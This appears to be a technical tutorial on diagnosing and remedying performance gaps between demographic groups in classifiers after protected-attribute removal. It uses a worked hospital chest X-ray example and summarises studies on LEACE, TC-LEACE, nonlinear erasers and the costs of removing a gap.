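The last point of the gap is smaller than the uncertainty, so the auditor stops there. The hospital should start relabelling first, even though it comes late in the table, because specialists need time to reread images and every other test relies on the labels.

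### A threshold that suits only one group

To test whether a shared threshold causes the gap, the auditor uses validation data to choose a threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false positive rate, then compares their true positive rates on the test set. The false positive rates have to match because lowering any group's threshold raises its true positive rate.

At the hospital, the FPR is 0.16 in group 0 and 0.12 in group 1. Lowering group 1's threshold by about 0.15 standard deviations raises its FPR to 0.16 and its TPR from 0.72 to 0.76. The removal itself caused this mismatch. With base rates of 20% in group 0 and 32% in group 1, the offset identity implies that healthy members of group 1 score about 0.15 lower than healthy members of group 0.

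*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports signs of the same problem in real heads. On MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest TPR in 60 of 117 heads, compared with about 29 expected by chance. When both rates are low, the group's scores are low relative to the threshold. The FPR differences were just as large when the features came from a network with random weights, so they can appear even if a network has learned nothing about race.

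The evidence that these heads rank patients equally well in each group is weaker. The median race difference in AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, and a difference typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant. A new threshold may therefore close part of a gap while a real difference in ranking remains.

If staff use the scores only for ranking, there is no threshold to reset, and the auditor should check the AUROCs across groups instead.

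### Different base rates or case mix

Balancing the test set can't show whether unequal base rates during fitting cause a TPR gap. The TPR counts only ill people, so adding or dropping healthy people leaves it unchanged. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) describes resampling test images to give the groups equal representation and keep disease prevalence constant, so that differences in AUROC reflect the model. But apart from chance, a group's AUROC doesn't depend on its size or base rate in the test set either, so this resampling can't detect an effect that base rates had during fitting.

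The auditor instead must repeat the removal and the training on data with equal base rates, as described earlier. If both of the hospital's groups had a base rate of 20% and the head separated ill from healthy patients as well as before, the gap would fall from 12 to about 6 points. Those 6 points include the 4 that the threshold test found, so the auditor cannot add the two results.

The auditor can measure the effect of case mix, the range of patients within one outcome, with the weighted comparison described earlier. In group 0, 60% of the effusions are large, compared with 40% in group 1. The head detects 94% of large effusions and 69% of small ones in group 0. With group 1's mix, group 0's TPR would be 0.4 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.79 instead of 0.84, so case mix accounts for 5 points of the gap.

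This calculation is one half of a decomposition in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which compares a model's performance on two populations. Let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the error rates in groups 0 and 1 among people with characteristics x, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the two groups. The difference in error rates is

(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Only the mix of people changes in the bracket, and only the error rates of similar people change in the last term. After the threshold reset, the hospital's bracket is 5 points and its last term is 3. Economists have used the same idea, called Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study income gaps since 1973, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) recounts.

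In real data, age can account for much of a gap between groups defined by another attribute, such as insurance. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports that patients aged 60 or over made up 81% of radiographs from people with Medicare, but about 30% of those from people with Medicaid or private insurance. When the researchers compared patients within hospitals, the FPR differed significantly by insurance in 116 of 117 heads. When they also compared patients within age bands, that number fell to 18.

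Part of that fall comes from smaller samples, which make any difference harder to detect. But the median difference also fell, from 0.089 to 0.063, while the difference expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054. The remaining difference was only slightly larger than expected by chance, so age probably explains most of the insurance gap.

Pooling hospitals can similarly create an apparent gap. When all hospitals were pooled, 40 of the 117 heads had a significant race difference in AUROC, but none did within either of the two hospitals that record race. An auditor with data from several hospitals should therefore analyse each one separately.

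Weighting can adjust only for recorded characteristics. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an automatic search for subgroups in a task that included detecting enlarged hearts. The subgroups' TPRs ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 and their AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.89. These differences were wider than those between groups defined by recorded characteristics. If such hidden subgroups are more common in one race group, they can produce a race gap that weighting by age or sex does not remove.

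### Bias, variance and noise

The hospital's remaining 3-point gap is between similar patients. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split such gaps into bias, variance and noise. If we train the same type of head many times, each time on a new random sample of patients, the main prediction for a given embedding is the one that most of these heads make. The optimal prediction is the one with the lowest possible error rate.

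- Noise (N) is the error rate of the optimal prediction. It is above zero when patients with the same embedding have different outcomes.
- Bias (B) is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 otherwise.
- Variance (V) is the share of heads that depart from the main prediction.

Averaging over the members of group a gives its expected error rate γ_a, which can be the overall error rate, the FPR or the false-negative rate:

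γ_a = N_a + B_a + V_a

The gap is then

|γ₀ − γ₁| = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, noise and variance must be weighted before they add up to the error rate. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain embedding are ill, and 70% of the heads label them as ill. The main prediction is optimal, so the bias is 0. The heads' average error rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Variance contributes 0.30. The weight on noise is twice the share of heads that make the optimal prediction, minus 1, which is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so noise contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

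If only 30% of the heads labelled these patients as ill, the main prediction would be wrong, and any head that differed from it would make the optimal prediction. Variance would then have a negative weight, so more variance would mean fewer errors. The error rate would be 1 − 0.30 − 0.08 = 62%.

An auditor can estimate variance by training heads on bootstrap samples and counting how often they disagree. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because nobody knows the optimal prediction, a difficulty that *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also describes. When two heads use the same embeddings, their noise is equal and cancels out of a comparison. Removal may delete information about the disease and so add noise, which would not cancel out of a comparison before and after removal.

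### Too little data for one group

A learning curve shows whether a group's error rate is still falling as its training data grow. The auditor trains heads with increasing numbers of group 1 patients, measures the error rate on the same test set each time, and fits the curve that Chen and colleagues use:

error rate = α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training patients, and δ is the error rate due to bias and noise, which would remain even with unlimited data.

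At the hospital, heads trained with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 patients from group 1 miss 28%, 26% and 24% of the group's effusions at the reset threshold. The curve 0.20 + 1.8/√n, where n is the number of group 1 patients, fits these results. It predicts a miss rate of 22% with 8,000 patients, the number that group 0 contributes to training, so lack of data accounts for 2 points of the gap. Unlike the threshold and case-mix results, this estimate is an extrapolation.

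In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on the Adult census data, the gap in false-negative rates between men and women fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They projected that gaps of 0.04 in the false-negative rate and 0.08 in the false-positive rate would remain even with unlimited data, so collecting more records of the same kind would not close either gap.

Their noise estimates for men conflict, which leaves the rest of the split uncertain. One method gave noise of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which would explain part of the difference in overall error rates. Another gave no more than 4% for men.

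Adding patients from group 1 also gives the group more influence on a shared head. To separate the two effects, the auditor can give group 1's existing records four times the weight. If that alone raises the TPR, the head was favouring group 0, and the problem is what Chen and colleagues call bias.

Poor results for a small group are not enough to show that scarce data caused them. *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model* (2024) reports an attempt to find the cause of performance gaps in a model that detects high blood pressure from photographs of the retina. The oldest age group had the lowest AUROC and made up only 2.5% of the images, so scarcity may have contributed to that gap. But AUROC also varied by 10% between assessment centres that were evenly represented. The researchers ruled out image quality and found no clear cause.

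### Noisy images and wrong labels

If one group's images are harder to read, the auditor can compare the groups on images of similar quality. A smaller gap in that comparison suggests that image quality contributes to the gap. But noise can still be a cause when both groups' images are equally noisy. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that in linear regression, the same amount of noise can cause larger errors for one group than for another.

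Suppose two equally large groups have the same average, as they do after removal, but the true signal has a variance of 1 in group 0 and 9 in group 1. Measurement adds noise with a variance of 1 in both groups. The best shared regression line multiplies each measurement's distance from the average by 5/6, and its mean squared error is 0.72 in group 0 and 0.94 in group 1.

Wrong labels are more serious because they affect the measurement as well as the head. Suppose each group has 200 ill patients, and doctors recorded the illness in all 200 in group 0 but only 150 in group 1. The head detects 160 of the 200 in group 0. In group 1, it detects 120 of the 150 recorded patients and 10 of the 50 whom the doctors missed. The measured TPR is 0.80 in both groups, but group 1's true TPR is 130/200, or 0.65. New thresholds, weights and learning curves would all rely on the same records, so none would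 reveal this 15-point gap.

The specialist check of a random sample, described earlier, fixes this problem in the audit. The specialists should not see the old label or the patient's group either, and the sample has to include patients recorded as healthy whom the head also labelled healthy. An auditor who rechecks only the cases where head and label disagree would miss 40 of the 50 unrecorded patients in the example.

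Comparing raters with each other is quicker but less conclusive. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists disagreed about equally often across most subgroups of CheXpert, and concludes that label noise probably contributed little to the gaps. That is reasonable evidence against random errors, but raters who overlook the same signs in the same group will agree, so low disagreement cannot rule out a shared bias.

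Some label errors arise before anyone looks at an image, because a patient who never gets a test is usually recorded as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) uses theory and simulations to show that testing one group less than another at the same level of risk can produce a performance gap if the groups' risks are distributed differently. Rereading existing images cannot correct these labels, so the auditor has to compare testing rates among patients with similar symptoms.

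How label errors affect the head depends on how easily it can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives the reason as a formula:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

For a given image, the probability of a disease label is the average of each group's probability of that label, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to the group. If the image reveals the group, a model can learn one group's wrong labels without applying them to the others; otherwise, the errors affect predictions for every group.

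Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this on 11 combinations of data set and attribute. They relabelled a quarter of one group's positive training cases as negative and evaluated the models on the original labels. Models could predict group membership with AUROCs from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where that AUROC was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. As the AUROC rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group lost little.

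Direction removal makes groups harder to tell apart, so by the same formula it may spread label errors across groups. For example, if doctors miss a quarter of the cases in group 1 and none in group 0, and group 1 makes up 20% of the ill patients, a head that cannot distinguish the groups learns from records that omit 5% of all cases. This helps group 1 and slightly harms group 0. If group 1 makes up 80% of the ill patients, the records omit 20% of all cases, and the gap closes mainly because the head gets worse for group 0.

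Label errors can also look like a threshold problem. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues trained a model to identify dense breast tissue in mammograms. For images from one manufacturer's machines, which made up 89% of the data, they relabeled 30% of the patients in the lower of two dense categories as "not dense".

The model's TPR for this group was 0.915 with correct labels throughout. It fell only to 0.898 when the training labels were wrong but the researchers set the threshold with correct validation labels. When the validation labels were wrong too, it fell to 0.518, because correct detections of mislabelled images counted as false positives and the threshold had to rise to keep the FPR at 10%. An auditor who reset the threshold with the same wrong labels would repeat the mistake.

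### A relation that differs between groups

The same embedding may mean disease in one group and health in the other, as in the exclusive-or example. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, measure how much a shared classifier loses in this situation. Let L_s(h) be the loss of classifier h in group s. Their "benefit of splitting" is

min over h of [max over s of L_s(h)] − max over s of [min over h of L_s(h)]

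The loss from sharing a classifier head is the worst-served group's loss with the best shared classifier, minus the worst-served group's loss when each group has its own best classifier. It can't be negative with unlimited data. It is largest when the two groups' inputs overlap and similar inputs correspond to different outcomes in each group. If the inputs barely overlap, a flexible shared classifier can apply a different rule to each group. Removing protected-attribute directions makes the groups' embeddings overlap more, so it can increase this loss.

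With limited data, separate heads can be less accurate for every group. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that fitting a classifier for each group raised both groups' error rates, because each classifier was trained on fewer people. So the relation may still differ between groups even if separate heads bring no improvement.

A head with attribute interactions needs less data:

score = b + w·x + z(c + v·x)

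Here z is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The number c shifts all of group 1's scores, and v changes the head's weights on the embedding for that group. A penalty on v keeps those weights close to the shared ones unless the data support a difference.

The auditor fits the shared head, then adds the constant shift c, then adds v. If c closes the gap, the problem was the threshold. If closing the gap requires v, and v raises the AUROC within group 1, the relation probably differs between groups, because a constant shift cannot change that AUROC. Higher overall accuracy is not enough evidence of a different relation, since the added terms restore the group information that the removal took away.

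A further clue is which performance measures match. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to derive what the best possible shared predictor guarantees when the groups differ in only one way:

| How the groups differ | What they share | Equal calibration guaranteed? | Equal TPR and FPR guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Risk for a given input | Yes | No |
| Base rate | Inputs among people with the same outcome | No | Yes |
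| Appearance of the disease | Base rate | No | No |
| Risk for a given input | Mix of inputs | No | No |

If groups have equal calibration but different TPRs, this suggests that their mix of patients differs. If calibration differs too, the disease may look different in each group, or the same input may carry a different risk. A poorly fitted head can also produce this pattern.

The auditor should apply the table to a head trained before the removal. When groups differ only in their base rates, the attribute direction is the same as the direction that separates ill from healthy patients, so removing it leaves a linear head with no signal for the disease.

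### Attribute information in a nonlinear head

To test whether a multilayer head uses nonlinear attribute information, the auditor trains linear and multilayer heads before and after a nonlinear removal and compares the four gaps. Suppose the gap falls from 6 to 5 points with linear heads and from 10 to 5 with multilayer heads. The gap falls 4 points more with multilayer heads, which suggests that the multilayer head was using nonlinear attribute information.

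This test depends on the removal working, but Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods left much of the demographic information in place. If the gap doesn't change, the auditor has to check with new probes whether the information is gone. The auditor also has to remove the information among people with the same outcome, because matching the groups overall can create a new gap.

Parikh and colleagues trained representations to match across groups within each outcome. On Adult, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.28 to 0.08, and AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.86. On Communities and Crime, a data set about US communities, the probes' score for predicting the attribute within outcomes fell from 0.66 to 0.57, but the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Attribute information within outcomes probably contributed to the first gap. The second gap either had another source or was sustained by the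 information that remained. This test also needs a control that adds enough random noise to reduce the head's accuracy by the same amount.

The hospital's auditor can skip this test because the head is linear.

### Signal that bypasses the removal

Removing a direction changes only the layer where the engineer removes it. If the head also receives the patient's age or the type of scanner, those inputs can carry the group signal. In a knowledge-tracing network that Hounzinhin and colleagues studied, most of the predicted gap remained for this reason. Layers after the removal can also rebuild the signal from the information that remains, as early layers did in speech models.

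To check whether other inputs contribute to the gap, the auditor replaces every edited embedding with the average embedding. If the groups' scores still differ, the difference must come from something other than the embeddings. The auditor can then shuffle one of the other inputs among people with the same outcome, which breaks its link with the group but keeps its link with the outcome. If the gap shrinks, that input probably contributes to it. Shuffling can create impossible patients, such as one with a child's radiograph and an age of 80, and the head's errors on them are weak evidence about its errors on real patients.

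For later layers, repeating the linear probe after each one shows where the signal returns.

Hounzinhin and colleagues studied models that update a representation over time, in which a student's next state depends on the current state, the tutor's action and a constant. They removed the group direction from all three, because if it is removed only from the state, the action or the constant can reintroduce it at the next step.

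The hospital's head reads only the edited embedding, and no layers lie between them, so neither route is open.

### Why the parts are not causal shares

The 4, 5 and 2 points in the hospital's table depend on how the auditor ran the tests. If the auditor had instead weighted group 1's patients to match group 0's mix, resetting the threshold first would have attributed 4.4 points to the threshold and 5.4 to case mix. Weighting first would have attributed 3.8 points to the threshold and 6.0 to case mix.

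The order of the tests can change the result much more when the tests overlap. Fitting a head with its own constant c for group 1 has the same effect as giving that group a new threshold. If the auditor had fitted that head first, the threshold test would have found almost nothing. An audit report should therefore state the order of the tests and which group's mix served as the standard. It should also give an interval for each part of the gap, which the auditor can get by repeating the whole sequence on bootstrap samples of patients.

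Even a part that stays the same in every order is not a cause. The threshold accounts for 4 points, but it was wrong for group 1 because the engineer removed a direction from groups with different base rates. Case mix accounts for 5 points, but group 1 may have more small effusions because of how its doctors refer patients for X-rays. The head still misses effusions in the patients behind those 5 points.

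## Choosing a remedy and estimating its cost

The hospital's auditor traced 4 points of the 12-point gap to the threshold, 5 to the mix of large and small effusions, and 2 to a shortage of training data. Removing the attribute more thoroughly across all patients would address none of these causes. Each needs its own remedy, and the remedies differ in cost and in whether staff have to know a patient's group.

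### Repairs that leave the embedding alone

The quickest repair is to set a separate, lower threshold for group 1. The hospital could instead lower the threshold by the same amount for everyone, which would help group 1 just as much without requiring anyone to record group membership. Group 0's TPR would also rise, to about 0.87, so the gap would shrink only from 12 points to 11. Group 0's FPR would rise to about 0.20. An auditor who looked only at the gap would reject this option, even though it would find more effusions in both groups.

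To reduce the part of the gap due to case mix, the hospital needs a head that detects small effusions more often, which it can train without using the protected attribute. If extra training images of small effusions raised their detection rate from 69% to 80% in both groups, this part of the gap would fall from 5 points to about 3.

More data from group 1 brings diminishing returns. On the learning curve from the previous section, the first 2,000 additional patients raise the TPR by about 1.2 points, and the next 4,000 by only 0.8. If the labels are wrong, the hospital has to correct them before it collects more data labeled the same way.

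Group-aware training changes how much each group counts when the engineer fits the head. The engineer can give one group's records more weight, or use a method such as GroupDRO, which focuses on the group with the highest loss. Both need attribute labels for the training data only. They help if the shared head favours the larger group, but they cannot supply information that the embedding lacks. If the same embedding indicates disease in one group and health in another, the head needs separate weights for each group, and choosing the right weights requires knowing every new patient's attribute.

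### Using the attribute at decision time

Using separate thresholds or weights for different groups may be illegal. In hiring, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that EU data-protection law treats health data, including disability, as a special category. Elsewhere, the law may restrict using a protected attribute in individual decisions, while some laws require targeted support for disadvantaged students, so the same repair can be required in one setting and forbidden in another.

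The main ethical objection to using the attribute openly is that two people with the same evidence of disease can receive different decisions. Refusing to use it openly doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because direction removal can have the same effect less visibly, as in the earlier example with different base rates.

A further, practical objection is that someone has to define the groups, and the labels can be missing, outdated or wrong. In Eedi, a data set of pupils' answers to mathematics questions, only 29% of pupils have a recorded value for financial disadvantage. Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend documenting where the labels come from and how often they are wrong, giving people a way to correct them, and reporting results for people without labels.

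### Putting the direction back, or removing a different one

If the removal caused the gap, the engineer can undo the removal. This requires no labels, but it brings back whatever the removal was meant to prevent, such as the model using chest tubes as a shortcut.

He and colleagues propose a third option, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises the group averages separately among people with the outcome and people without it. When base rates differ, a useful linear representation cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each outcome, so TC-LEACE gives up overall equality.

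The formula has the same form as the one for LEACE:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_C W (x − μ)

As before, μ is the mean embedding, W is the whitening map and W⁺ reverses it, but the projection is different. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between embedding and attribute among people with and without the outcome. P_C projects onto the directions Wc₁ and Wc₀, so TC-LEACE deletes at most two directions. Fitting it requires outcome and attribute labels for the same people, but applying it to a new patient requires neither label.

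In the example with different base rates, the first number, u, tracks the disease and the second, v, records the group. Among people with the same diagnosis, only v differs between the groups on average. TC-LEACE therefore leaves u unchanged and replaces v with its best linear prediction from u. A head trained on the result has a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16 in both groups, whereas ordinary removal left TPRs of 0.84 and 0.58. The hospital could also use TC-LEACE to avoid the threshold problem without asking for anyone's group.

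He and colleagues tested it on the chest-tube data with RAD-DINO embeddings:

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Untreated pneumothorax, linear head | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated pneumothorax, linear head | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax, multilayer head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, best probe, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
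| Tube, linear probe, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE cut the linear head's loss of AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042. Nonlinear probes still predicted the tube about as well as they did after LEACE, and the linear probe stayed above chance on new patients. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the fitting data contained only about 100 images with a tube, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions precisely. When TC-LEACE was fitted on the same embeddings used for probing, the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups.

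The benefit of TC-LEACE over LEACE depends on a strong link between attribute and outcome. Across the 85 pairs of facial attributes in CelebA, the benefit was concentrated in the third of pairs with the strongest links. In the third with the weakest links, TC-LEACE did slightly worse. The overall improvement on CelebA was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

These experiments measured how well heads predicted the outcome and how much information about the attribute probes could recover. They did not test whether TC-LEACE closes gaps between demographic groups. The closest evidence is that the AUROC gap between treated and untreated pneumothorax fell from 6.3 points to 3.3.

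TC-LEACE may also level down if the disease is harder to detect in one group. Suppose the representation is a single number that averages 0 for healthy people in both groups, but 2 for ill people in group 0 and 1 for ill people in group 1. TC-LEACE can equalise the averages among ill people only by deleting the number. Real embeddings have other directions that can carry information about the disease, but the map still removes a signal that is stronger in one group.

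### How nonlinear erasers work

Nonlinear removal is worth considering if the tests in the previous section suggest that a multilayer head uses nonlinear attribute information. The three methods described here need attribute labels to be fitted, but not to be applied to new people.

Saillenfest and Lemberger use density matching, which searches for a projection that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. The engineer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the attribute. The search works better if LEACE first removes the difference between the group averages.

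*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) expands each embedding into a longer list of cosine features that approximates a Gaussian kernel, then averages these features within each group to get the group's prototype. It deletes the directions along which the prototypes differ and passes the remaining features to the head. Many nonlinear differences between the groups' original embeddings become differences between averages in the expanded space, where a projection can remove them. Differences that do not show up in the prototypes can survive.

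Simai and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns the embedding into a code, which is the head's only input. The decoder reconstructs the embedding from the code and the person's group. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between code and group. Because the decoder receives the group separately, the encoder can leave it out of the code without making the reconstruction worse.

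Their proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the attribute. Disease violates this assumption when its base rate differs between groups. In their simulation, the code kept information unrelated to the attribute but lost more of the related information as its link to the attribute grew stronger.

### What happened to the gaps

The table shows results for predicting occupation from a biography, with gender as the protected attribute, and sentiment from a tweet, with dialect as the protected attribute. The gaps are averages over the classes, calculated as in the earlier biography experiments.

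| Data and study | Method | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger | Density matching, 350 dimensions kept | 79.5% → 72.7% | 0.156 → 0.104 |
| | Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 79.5% → 54.1% | 0.156 → 0.082 |
| Biographies, Mogharabin and colleagues | LEACE | 80.9% → 80.7% | 0.162 → 0.145 |
| | Earlier kernel erasure | 80.9% → 79.8% | 0.162 → 0.165 |
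| | KINDER | 80.9% → 81.9% | 0.162 → 0.152 |
| Tweets, Saillenfest and Lemberger | Density matching, 75 dimensions kept | 75.8% → 73.5% | 0.150 → 0.101 |
| | Density matching, 15 dimensions kept | 75.8% → 70.2% | 0.150 → 0.051 |
| Tweets, Mogharabin and colleagues | LEACE | 80.1% → 79.9% | 0.175 → 0.186 |
| | Earlier kernel erasure | 80.1% → 79.2% | 0.175 → 0.167 |
| | KINDER | 80.1% → 79.2% | 0.175 → 0.141 |

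Density matching narrowed the gap on biographies by about a third, but accuracy fell by almost 7 percentage points. With 350 dimensions, the measured gap was 0.104. It would have been about 0.143 if every TPR had fallen in proportion to accuracy, so lost accuracy alone does not explain the narrowing.

On tweets, Saillenfest and Lemberger cut the gap by two thirds and lost fewer than 6 points. Their tweet data contain equal numbers of each dialect and each sentiment, whereas many occupations are mostly male or mostly female. That could explain why removal lost fewer points on tweets than on occupations, although the tasks differ in other ways.

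Nonlinear removal was not consistently better than linear removal. LEACE narrowed the average gap on biographies more than KINDER did, but KINDER reduced the largest gap for any occupation from 0.473 to 0.415, while LEACE reduced it to 0.452. The expanded features may also help the head predict, so some of KINDER's results could come from the expansion instead of the removal.

Mogharabin and colleagues also tested hospital records. When the whole model was trained with KINDER, a combined measure of unfairness by race fell from 23.2 to 15.4. With a new linear head afterwards, it fell only to 22.5, and the same measure for age rose from 2.5 to 7.1. An earlier kernel erasure method roughly doubled the race measure, to 46.2. The measure averages several fairness criteria, including demographic parity, so it can improve without any change in error rates. In a regression task on the same records,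 KINDER reduced the average error for the worst-served race group from 3.24 to 3.07 but raised it for the worst-served combination of attributes from 5.55 to 7.01.

Stronger matching can be especially damaging when the head stays frozen. Simai and colleagues converted the embeddings of women's biographies to resemble men's and passed them to an occupation head trained on the original embeddings. Unlike erasure, this use of their method requires knowing which biographies are women's.

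| TPR gap with a frozen head | BERT | DeepSeek | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the averages | 0.109 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| Matching averages and covariances | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.141 |
| Decoder method | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.097 |

Matching the covariances as well as the averages widened the gap by about 40% to 55% and lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. This is probably because matching averages just shifts the embeddings, while matching covariances also stretches and rotates them, so the head's old weights fit them less well. The researchers did not report the gap without any conversion, so we can't tell whether the other two methods narrowed it.

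### Adversarial training on echocardiograms

Adversarial training is meant to keep the encoder from learning the attribute. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder learns to make that prediction harder. Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, tested this on 7,169 heart ultrasound studies from a Boston hospital. They trained an encoder to combine all the videos from a study, then fitted logistic heads for 21 tasks, such as detecting a weak heart muscle.

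The heads' AUROC differed between race groups (P = 0.001). The researchers found no evidence that the new encoder or mild adversarial training reduced the differences (P = 0.622), though the test does not rule out a small reduction. Stronger adversarial training made sex somewhat harder to predict but not race, and it substantially lowered performance in every group. Because adversarial training failed to remove race information, the study does not show how removing it would affect the disparities.

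### The minimum cost of removing a predicted gap

Hounzinhin and colleagues derive the smallest possible increase in mean squared error from removing a predicted gap, the difference between the groups' average predictions. An engineer can use this result to estimate part of the tradeoff in advance. It does not apply to gaps in TPR or FPR.

Suppose the predictor uses only the embedding x. Let f*(x) be the best prediction, the average outcome among people with that embedding, and let q(x) be the share of those people who belong to group 1. Groups 0 and 1 make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the population, and Δ is the predicted gap of f*.

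1. Replace f* with f* + h, where h is some change that depends on x. The mean squared error rises by the average of h². Nothing offsets this increase, because the errors of f* average zero at every x.
2. The predicted gap of any score is its covariance with the attribute Z divided by p₀p₁. Since h depends only on x, Cov(h, Z) equals Cov(h, q).
3. To remove the gap, h must therefore satisfy Cov(h, q) = −p₀p₁Δ.
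4. A squared covariance is never larger than the product of the two variances. The average of h² is therefore at least (p₀p₁Δ)² / Var(q).
5. Let R² = Var(q) / (p₀p₁), the share of the variation in group membership that the embedding explains. Substituting this gives

minimum extra error = p₀p₁Δ² / R²

The best change is a multiple of q(x) − p₁. It lowers predictions for people whose embeddings resemble those of the group with the higher average, and raises predictions for everyone else.

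With equally large groups, Δ = 0.1 and R² = 0.05, the minimum added error is 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.05. For comparison, always predicting 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome gives a squared error of 0.25. The added error grows with the square of the change in the gap, so halving the gap instead of closing it adds a quarter as much, or 0.0125.

The mean squared change in predictions is large because the predictor is not given each person's group, so shifting the group averages slightly requires large changes to many individual predictions. If it were given each person's group, it could close the same gap of 0.1 by raising one group's predictions by 0.05 and lowering the other's by 0.05, for a mean squared change of only 0.0025.

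The minimum increase in mean squared error also equals the variance of f* times its squared correlation with q. Removing the gap adds no error if the group signal q is uncorrelated with the prediction f*, but adds a lot if they are strongly correlated, even when the embedding barely predicts the group. Among students of the Open University, the predicted gaps by disability and gender were similar, at 0.029 and 0.024. The embedding explained 0.4% of the variation in disability and 6% of the variation in gender, and removing the disability gap added about eight times as much error as removing the gender gap.

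When the head is linear and f* and q are both restricted to linear functions, LEACE followed by retraining reaches the minimum exactly, so no other linear removal method can go below it.

### Students whose gap disappeared from the model

Hounzinhin and colleagues removed protected-attribute directions from models that forecast a student's next state from the current one. In the Eedi data, disadvantaged pupils scored 0.085 lower than others on a running measure of correct answers, but after the removal the model predicted that they would score 0.0005 higher than others. The models also predicted almost no gap between groups of Open University students, or between stronger and weaker schools in ASSISTments, a tutoring data set.

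The damage came specifically from deleting the group direction. On ASSISTments, deleting four directions chosen for their link to the group raised the forecast error for knowledge from 0.007 to 0.058. LEACE, which deletes only one direction, raised it to 0.055. Deleting four random directions did much less harm.

They then studied a knowledge-tracing network, which predicts whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. On Eedi, the original network predicted a gap of 0.048, while the observed gap was 0.082. They tried four ways of removing the predicted gap and measured the loss of accuracy as the increase in Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability.

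| Removal | Share of predicted gap left | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE on the network's hidden state | 61% | 0.008 |
| LEACE on the hidden state, separately for each skill | 43% | 0.010 |
| Further training with a penalty on the gap | 3% | 0.022 |
| Correction of the output | 3% | 0.021 |

Most of the gap did not pass through the erased hidden state, because the output layer also receives the skill that the next question tests, and disadvantaged pupils get questions on different skills. The output correction avoids this problem by fitting a second model, s, that predicts the group from the same inputs, and subtracting a multiple of s − average(s) from the prediction. When the researchers reduced this correction until it left the same gap as LEACE on the hidden state, it raised the Brier score by 0.0033, less than half as much as LEACE did. An engineer who has to remove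 a predicted gap should therefore correct the output.

The correction doesn't require knowing anyone's group at decision time, but a poor group model raises its cost. In the cost formula, R² is replaced by the squared correlation between s and Z, which can never be larger than R². In one constructed example, a group model that missed an interaction between two inputs doubled the cost from 0.5 to 1.0, even though its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

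### Estimating the cost before use

The formula assumes the best possible predictor, which no engineer has. With a real one, the correction can cost more or less than the formula suggests, because it may worsen or partly offset existing errors. Hounzinhin and colleagues therefore propose a three-stage audit of the correction that the engineer actually builds:

1. **Fit.** Train the predictor and the group model on the training set.
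2. **Estimate.** Set the size of the correction on separate validation data, and measure its cost there with a bootstrap interval. Abstain if there is no clear predicted gap, if the group model has no detectable link to the group, or if the estimated cost varies too much when the group model is refitted.
3. **Test.** Apply the fixed correction to a third set. Check that this set has a gap to remove, that the correction leaves no more than 20% of it in either direction, and that the cost matches the estimate.

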